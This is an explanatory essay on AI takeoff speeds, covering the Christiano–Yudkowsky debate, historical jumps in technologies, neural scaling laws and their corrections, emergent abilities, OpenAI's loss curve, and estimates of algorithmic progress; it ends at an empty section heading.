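- AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at that rate.
- About five years had passed, so AlphaZero was 11 years ahead.

Faster hardware during play accounted for at least two of those years, and DeepMind's method of having programs play each other probably exaggerated the gap. Even so, Christiano's best guess was about ten years, up from the "more like a few years" he had given a week earlier. He had a good answer to the concern about hindsight, because his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But the calculation supported Yudkowsky on the size of the jump. Ten years is also the threshold for what AI Impacts calls a substantial discontinuity.

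Christiano's explanation is that almost nobody had invested in computer Go. A single programmer had written most of Zen, one of the strongest earlier programs, and DeepMind put far more engineering into the first version of AlphaGo than anyone had put into a Go program before. If he is right, progress should look smoother when measured against money and effort than against time.

Programmers had worked much harder on chess than on Go. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no sudden jump equal to ten or more years' worth of progress in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The ratings come from a Swedish association that never tested AlphaZero or Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, so they may omit the programs most likely to break the trend. Still, Christiano would expect progress in chess to be smoother than in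 Go.

Protein folding is harder for Christiano to explain. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and Yudkowsky says its accuracy shocked specialists who had already seen the first AlphaFold. Protein folding was an established scientific problem, not a game that one programmer worked on at home. Christiano said he didn't know how many people worked on it and guessed that the result had little economic value. Its scientific value, at least, was large, since two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

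The investment explanation is plausible for Go, but nobody in the exchange had figures for spending on Go programs, and Christiano said he would need to know how progress depended on spending to make a precise prediction. The explanation is also easy to defend after the fact. Go was a neglected problem, but it was part of software, on which companies were spending billions. After any jump, a defender can define the field narrowly enough to say that few people were working on it. The explanation can be properly tested only if somebody lists the crowded fields in advance and then sees which ones jump.

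### Are innovations in AI unusually large?

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about similar questions in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the Industrial Revolution, which happened over decades rather than at a single moment, as many people improved many technologies and each improvement made others possible.

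Hanson has since developed this into an argument about "lumpiness", or how much of a field's progress comes from a few large innovations. He argues that most fields have many innovations, most of them small, and he sees no sign that AI is different. Part of his evidence comes from academic citations. In every field, a few papers collect far more citations than the rest. If AI depended unusually heavily on a few great insights, this inequality should be greater in AI, but it is similar across fields.

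Citations are an indirect measure, though, because a paper may be cited for being fashionable or providing a useful dataset rather than for how much it improved anyone's system. AI could also have an ordinary distribution of citations even if most later progress depended on one idea, such as the transformer.

Yudkowsky replies that events have refuted Hanson. He told Christiano that people who accepted Hanson's arguments in 2008 were unprepared for AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. GPT-3 does count against Hanson's expectation that AI would need separate advances for separate tasks, because one model could do many tasks. It is weaker evidence that progress depends on large insights, because GPT-3 had a similar design to GPT-2 and about a hundred times as many parameters, so much of its improvement came from scale. AI's abilities can therefore jump even when the ideas behind them are small.

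### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts tried to replace the exchange of opposing examples with a systematic search for sudden technological progress. It collected suggestions from its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and the public, and offered a bounty for good ones. It then looked for measures with enough historical data, ending up with 38 trends in 21 areas. Because it deliberately sought cases likely to show jumps, AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper limit on how often such jumps occur in similar technologies.

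Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. The researchers counted 88 such jumps but judged only 20 of them robust. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
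| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
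| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Several of these records are poor measures of what engineers were trying hardest to achieve. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, but it was inaccurate and did little damage. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for the 16 trends about product features, such as size, and 0.7 for the other 22. This supports Christiano's claim that measures are jumpier when people aren't working directly to improve them.

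Other jumps happened because a technology didn't count until it passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes didn't have the range until 1919, and by then they could cross about four times as fast as a liner. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have foreseen a similar jump when missiles gained the range to cross the ocean. So people can predict a jump in the measure they care about from a smooth trend in something else, if they know which threshold matters.

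Nuclear weapons are the best historical example for Yudkowsky's view. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The physics was new, the reaction needed a minimum amount of material, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection, suggesting that even the atomic bomb might fit the earlier trend on a graph of destruction per dollar. Christiano considers the bomb close to the most extreme case he can imagine for AI. He stresses that the United States already accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

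On average, about 14% of the total progress in each trend came from clear jumps of more than a century's progress. Since the researchers had looked for jumpy trends, this suggests that most progress in most technologies is gradual. Jumps still matter, though, because about a third of the trends had at least one. They also tended to come with lasting changes in speed. Grace counted 15 trends in which the growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She regards this as a quick observation that needs checking, but it matches what happened to image recognition after 2012.

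The study is less informative about AI. Only two of its trends, image recognition and chess, involved AI, and its ten-year threshold is too high to include the smaller jumps that matter in deep learning.

### What would count against each side

If world output doubled in one year without an earlier four-year doubling, that would refute Christiano's forecast, but the evidence would come too late to be much use. He also named earlier signs. If AI can become dangerous out of nowhere, he said, products earning $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. He would be surprised if a research project produced something worth far more than it cost, though he expects occasional exceptions. The clearest evidence against him would be a small team suddenly overtaking several well-funded laboratories at a task they were all trying to improve. He said he would also move closer to Yudkowsky's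 view if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky's view is harder to test, because he expects many trends to continue until shortly before AGI. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky treated surprises as successes without having predicted them. For Codex, OpenAI's early model for writing computer code, Christiano expected revenue to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he couldn't claim to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt forward in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it, so neither outcome would support his view.

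Yudkowsky did commit himself on some points. Christiano expected AI to attract trillions of dollars in investment, and earn similar revenue, before it could do most AI research on its own. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He also agreed that 10% annual world economic growth, clearly caused by AI, would look much more like Christiano's prediction than his own. A long period in which AI transformed one industry after another, with each new system only modestly better than the last, would therefore count against his view.

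Some outcomes would fit both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views. In the conversation with Christiano and colleagues, Cotra observed that Yudkowsky's range for the final stage of takeoff ran from two hours to a couple of years, and that Christiano expects roughly a couple of years. The two men later found a nearer-term question to bet on, how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

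## What does scaling up a model let researchers predict?

Researchers use scaling laws to predict a large model's loss from a formula fitted to much smaller models. They write down the prediction before training the large model, which avoids a problem that makes Yudkowsky distrust smooth graphs: people often choose what to plot after they know what happened. These forecasts of loss have been very accurate, but forecasts of what the larger model will be able to do have a more mixed record.

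### How loss depends on scale

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that their loss followed three formulas:

- L = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076, when only the number of parameters limits the model
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 ÷ D)^0.095, when only the amount of data does
- L = (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ C)^0.050, when only compute does

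L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions), and D is the number of training tokens. C is compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more because they determine how quickly loss falls.

These formulas are power laws, so multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Ten times more compute cuts it by 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and halving it would take about a million times more compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

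Loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict every word of a text from the words before it. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their trend would have to flatten out eventually, but their formulas have no lower limit. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used one that does:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited data. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted E, A, B, α and β to the models' losses.

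The team then built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so Chinchilla used about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If a developer has ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. The table uses corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

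| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 10 times more | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.9211 |
| 100 times more | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053, or 2.7%, and raises the typical probability the model gives the correct next token from 13.9% to 14.6%. The next tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.035. Each increase removes about a third of the remaining loss that scaling can remove, but most of the total loss is E, the floor that scaling can't lower.

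Kaplan and colleagues' formula would have predicted a fall of 11% instead of 2.7%. For small models, the two formulas nearly agree. With 400 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, the newer formula predicts that ten times more compute would lower the loss by about 12%. Their predictions differ more at larger scales, where the floor makes up more of the loss. A formula can therefore fit the experiments well and still be wrong about models far outside the range tested.

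### Two corrections

Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice on how to use extra compute, but it turned out to be wrong. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. Developers built increasingly large models, from GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters to one with 530 billion, and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

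They traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the parameters is. The learning rate normally shrinks during training, and a model does best if it stops shrinking at about the point when the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through a run as the result of training on less data. But the learning rate was still too high at that point, which made the loss higher than a properly scheduled short run would have given. This made data seem more important at small scales than at large ones. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

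DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla appeared. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was about 0.026 lower than Gopher's, half the reduction that ten times more compute would have achieved.

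Besiroglu and colleagues, at Epoch AI, then found a mistake in the correction. Hoffmann's team had used three methods to estimate the best balance of parameters and data. Two recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, but the third, a fitted formula, implied about 70. Besiroglu's team reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots on a published chart, refitted the formula and got about 20.

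The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Its confidence interval for how fast models should grow was so narrow that justifying it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

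The correction changed the forecasts but not the advice to grow parameters and data together. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the original constants give a loss of 1.921 even without the rounding error, and the corrected ones give 1.974. That difference is as large as the gain from ten times more compute, although both fits use the same set of experiments.

### Why might loss follow a power law?

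*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT, gives one explanation. A language model represents each token or concept as a direction in an internal space. This space usually has a few thousand dimensions, a number called the model's width, but the model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens and an even larger number of abstract concepts. It fits them in by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps cause errors, because activating one concept also slightly activates others.

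A wider model has less of this interference. The squared overlap between two random directions averages one half in two dimensions and one thousandth in a thousand dimensions. Doubling the width therefore halves the interference, and the error it causes should halve too.

According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, the team tested this on a simplified network whose overlap they could control. With little overlap, the network ignored rare concepts, and its error followed a power law only if the concepts' frequencies did. With a lot of overlap, the error was roughly proportional to one divided by the width, almost regardless of the frequencies. Real models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters resembled the second case. Their error was proportional to one divided by the width to the power 0.91, close to the theoretical power of 1.

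The theory also roughly fits the Chinchilla formula. If a transformer's depth grows in proportion to its width, its parameter count grows with the cube of its width. An error inversely proportional to the width would then be inversely proportional to the cube root of the parameter count. That is an exponent of about 0.33, close to the 0.35 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate for α, the formula's exponent for model size. However, this accounts only for the size of the model, not the amount of data. The researchers expect the law to break down once a model's width reaches the size of its vocabulary, since every token could then have its own direction.

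### Predicting GPT-4's performance in advance

The best-known test of a scaling law is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code.

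OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its forecasts before training finished. OpenAI published results showing an accurate forecast for the third-easiest group and said its forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

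OpenAI chose which results to publish and didn't disclose GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Delphi, a family of openly available models, provides more transparent evidence. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that Delphi's developers registered a forecast of the loss of their largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, using 300 times less compute than the model itself needed. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. That error is small even compared with the effect of using ten times more compute, which lowers the loss by only about 3% at this scale.

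Both forecasts assumed that the methods would stay the same as models were scaled up. OpenAI's small models, for example, used the same methods as GPT-4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as descriptions of particular experiments rather than universal theorems, because the slope can differ from one setting to another. Even a small change in method can make a forecast wrong. Chinchilla's network had the same basic design as Gopher's, but someone who perfectly predicted the loss of a larger Gopher would still have underestimated what the same compute could achieve.

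### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, performance began to improve sharply at about 2 × 10^22 training FLOP for GPT-3 and 10^23 for Google's LaMDA, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task. Wei and colleagues say better training data might lower it.

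In another case, researchers suspected a flaw in the method, but more scale was enough to improve the result. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, given one example, did no better than guessing. Its developers thought its design or training objective might be to blame, and suggested training a similarly large model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much compute.

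In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Quanta Magazine reports that when they scored addition problems digit by digit, larger models got steadily more digits right.

One wrong step can ruin the answer to a reasoning problem. In an invented example, a problem takes ten steps, and the chance of an error at each step halves whenever compute grows tenfold.

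| Compute | Chance that one step is right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 3.6 | 0.004% |
| 10 | 68% | 6.8 | 2% |
| 100 | 84% | 8.4 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 9.2 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 9.6 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 9.8 | 82% |

A researcher who tested only the first two models might conclude that the method doesn't work, even though the chance of getting a step right rises fastest between them.

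Taking logarithms makes the trend visible again. From the second row down, the negative natural logarithm of the last column is 3.86, 1.74, 0.83, 0.41 and 0.20, roughly halving each time, as the error per step does. This helps explain why OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval instead of the success rate itself. But researchers still have to measure the small models' success rates, and the first model in the table would solve a problem only about once in 27,000 attempts. OpenAI limited its forecasts to problems that every model solved at least once.

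Wei and colleagues had already suggested that all-or-nothing scoring might explain some of the jumps. On six of their tasks, small models' loss improved while their scores stayed close to chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur in classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists several tasks, including French–English translation, on which performance still jumps when researchers give partial credit.

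Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation on two multiple-choice exams. They counted correct answers and also measured the probability the models gave to the correct option and how far the probabilities for all the options were from the ideal. The last two measures are continuous, but they too improved noticeably only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. So the choice of score explains some jumps but not all.

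Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probability that models give to wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A larger model may raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% but still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen from 12% to 22%. Forecasters therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

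### Can researchers forecast scores on particular tasks?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed a simple trend as loss fell. On the others, scores fell, rose before falling, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

Small changes in the set-up could reverse a conclusion. On one reading-comprehension test, one training dataset seemed better when researchers measured loss on web text, and another seemed better when they measured it on computer code. On a common-sense test, one research group found an irregular trend and another a clean one, perhaps because they used different numbers of answer options. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two earlier projects, which may share biases. They think better techniques could make task scores more predictable.

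Loss indicates a model's abilities more consistently when researchers keep the training data the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which models trained on the same data had about the same abilities if they had the same loss, even when they differed in size, design or how they split text into tokens. Loss is therefore more useful for comparing models within one project than for comparing models from different companies.

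Forecasting methods have also improved. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues (2026) fit a scaling law directly to task scores instead of using loss. They used small experiments to forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, a much smaller extrapolation than in OpenAI's test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that learns the typical shapes of score curves, including curves that flatten or fall. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve.

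The most impressive result, from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), addresses the problem in the first row of the ten-step table, where a model almost never succeeds. The researchers give weak models hints, such as part of a worked solution. More help affects the score much as a larger model would, so they can fit one formula to both the amount of help and model size, and use it to predict a larger model's score without hints.

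The researchers tried this with the Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP of compute solved almost none. When shown worked solutions with half the words hidden, even models trained with about a thousandth of that compute solved more than 7%. For their best forecast, the researchers let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the weaker models' choice of words. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three tests, using hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

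With a more sensitive test, researchers can therefore predict some abilities that look emergent. But van Adrichem and colleagues already knew the larger models' scores, and their method needs a problem set with worked solutions, so it can't estimate when a model will solve a problem that no human has solved, as OpenAI's models began to do in 2026.

### OpenAI's loss curve

When Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in November 2026, the essay matched several points on the curve to the abilities that appeared there.

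| Loss | Model | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Make productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A 2026 model | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 began to solve them. Pachocki recalls solutions arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. He stresses that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses.

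Small differences in loss add up over a long text. A model with a loss 0.15 lower, as in the step from GPT-4 to the 2026 model, typically gives a particular correct passage of 100 tokens a probability about three million times higher. This makes large changes in ability plausible, but it doesn't show which abilities will change. The table also doesn't prove that lower loss caused the changes in ability. Mowshowitz points out that many other things about the models were improving at the same time, so some of the link may be a coincidence.

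Pachocki lists four problems with using loss as a shared measure of progress:

- Companies use different training data and different test text, so their numbers are hard to compare.
- Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made outside pretraining, including reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible on OpenAI's test.

Companies can compare their models if they share a test. Microsoft, with permission, used OpenAI's code to test its MAI-2 Base model and reported a loss of 0.819. It could compare this result directly with OpenAI's because both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Anthropic, which prefers to test abilities directly, had not published comparable figures by early December.

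A model with lower loss can also be less accurate, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose one model gives the right answer a 51% probability on each of ten yes-or-no questions. It gets all ten right and has an average loss of 0.67. Another model gives the right answer 99% on eight of the questions and 40% on the other two. It gets those two wrong, but its average loss is only 0.19 because its probabilities for the other eight right answers are so high.

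Pachocki expects new abilities when the loss falls from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, but it is hard to judge how large a step that is without knowing the floor. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the loss above the floor. If it is 0.3, the same step removes 15%. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability. Even with hundreds of training runs, the two fits of the Chinchilla data give different values for its floor, 1.69 and 1.82.

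The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve, which drops steeply in 2026, may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits it tests the models on only a small amount of text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test as a fixed snapshot of the company's code, so a change in the test text shouldn't be the cause of the drop.

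Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, with GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new method divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to about 1.01. That could hide real progress after GPT-4 and make the curve look too flat until 2025. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its method again. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead, which would avoid the problem.

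In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts of many abilities before training large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. Three and a half years later, Pachocki wrote that the next abilities to appear might be ones OpenAI was not yet testing for.

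## How much extra computing power is a new idea worth?

Scaling laws predict how well a method will perform with more compute. Researchers can also use them to estimate a new idea's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to perform as well as the new one. They can use these estimates to test Christiano's claim that newer ideas help about as much as a modest increase in model size.

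### Calculating the gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a recipe:

1. Train a model with the old method, using an amount of compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Train another with the new method and the same compute, and measure that.
3. Estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to match the better result.
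4. Divide C′ by C.

Both models should split their compute optimally between parameters and data. Otherwise, the new method may look good only because the old one was poorly set up.

The third step usually needs a scaling law. Suppose that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, as in Kaplan and colleagues' formula, and that an idea cuts loss by 3%. The old method then needs enough extra compute to multiply its loss by 0.97:

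(C′ ÷ C)^−0.05 = 0.97, so C′ ÷ C = 0.97^−20 ≈ 1.84

The idea is worth as much as multiplying compute by about 1.84. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 1.84 in about four and a half months (12 × ln 1.84 ÷ ln 5), so a field that missed the idea would reach the same loss that much later.

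The answer depends heavily on the choice of scaling law. The table repeats the calculation with the corrected Chinchilla formula, which has a floor, starting from Chinchilla's own model size and amount of training data.

| Cut in loss | Gain without a floor | Delay | Gain with a floor | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.5 months | 2.1 | 6 months |
| 3% | 1.8 | 4.5 months | 14 | 20 months |
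| 5% | 2.8 | 8 months | 260 | 3.5 years |
| 8% | 5.3 | 12 months | No finite value | Never |

Scaling can remove only a small part of Chinchilla's loss, so even a 3% cut takes a lot of compute. An 8% cut would bring the loss just below the formula's floor. If the floor is the lowest loss any model could have, no new idea could do that. But the floor is an estimate from one family of models, so a different method might get below it. The old method could then not match the new one's loss with any amount of compute.

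Combining several improvements can save less compute than multiplying their separate gains would predict. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5. With all the improvements together, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, whereas multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7 times less. Multiplying the gains claimed in many individual papers will therefore probably overestimate total progress.

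### How fast do methods improve overall?

Researchers can also measure how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls, without separating out the individual ideas. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarises two earlier attempts to do this in image recognition. In one, Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented well-known image classifiers and found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. This measures the gain directly, but only at AlexNet's error rate, which was easy to reach by 2019. The gain at the level of the best newer models may have been different.

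Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model based on scaling laws and found that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition halved every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold reduction each year. They credited better algorithms with 25–70% of the progress, more compute with 30–55% and more data with 10–30%. The ranges are too wide to show whether algorithms or compute mattered more.

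Ho and colleagues then did the same for language models, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, their formula treats each year of better methods as if it gave every developer more parameters and more data:

L = A ÷ (N × g^t)^α + B ÷ (D × h^t)^β

Here t is the years since a starting date, and g and h are the yearly improvements in how efficiently models use parameters and data. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the yearly saving in compute is g × h. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. The best fit is equivalent to a saving by a factor of about 2.7 per year. Over the whole period, growth in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did.

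The formula assumes that g and h are constant, so it can't be used to tell whether progress came steadily or in a few jumps, and any smooth curve drawn from it reflects that assumption. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the study's first author, acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is "clearly false", and that correcting it might make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

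Ho surveyed the evidence and found estimates of improvement in compute efficiency ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Many estimates come from comparing older models with newer ones that reach the same score using less compute, and there are few such models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold improvement each month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million, times a year. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, also inflates the estimates, because researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

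The newest estimate comes from an experiment by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, far less than the 44 that multiplying the two factors would give.

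| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Language-model loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 5 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
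| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 times |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including after pretraining | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

Patel and Han's range is narrow because they controlled the training themselves, but it covers only the error in their own experiment. They think some improvements in method may be worth more in bigger models, while the improvements in data may be worth less. They also left out synthetic data (text written by other models), better ways of splitting text into tokens, and everything that happens after pretraining. Ho's guess includes those things but rests on much weaker data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives another estimate, about 3.5 times a year. It uses METR's time horizons, which reflect training after pretraining, but relies on only two families of models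 to work out how the horizon depends on compute.

Several of these figures are close to three times a year, but such agreement can be a coincidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that this is true of three published estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, because two of them concern the cost of training a model and the other concerns the cost of running it.

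The cost of reproducing one old model gives a rough check. According to a passage about Karpathy's nanochat project quoted by Willison (2026), training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, cost about $43,000 originally and $73 in January 2026. The cost fell by a factor of about 600, or about 2.5 per year. If cheaper chips account for a factor of about ten, as they did up to 2024, better methods cut the cost by a factor of about 1.8 per year. This is closer to Patel and Han's figure than to Ho's guess, though it too applies to a small model.

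The uncertainty matters because the gains compound each year. Compute is growing fivefold a year, so methods that improve by a factor of 1.6 a year add comparatively little, while methods that improve by a factor of 10 contribute more than compute does.

### Improvements after training

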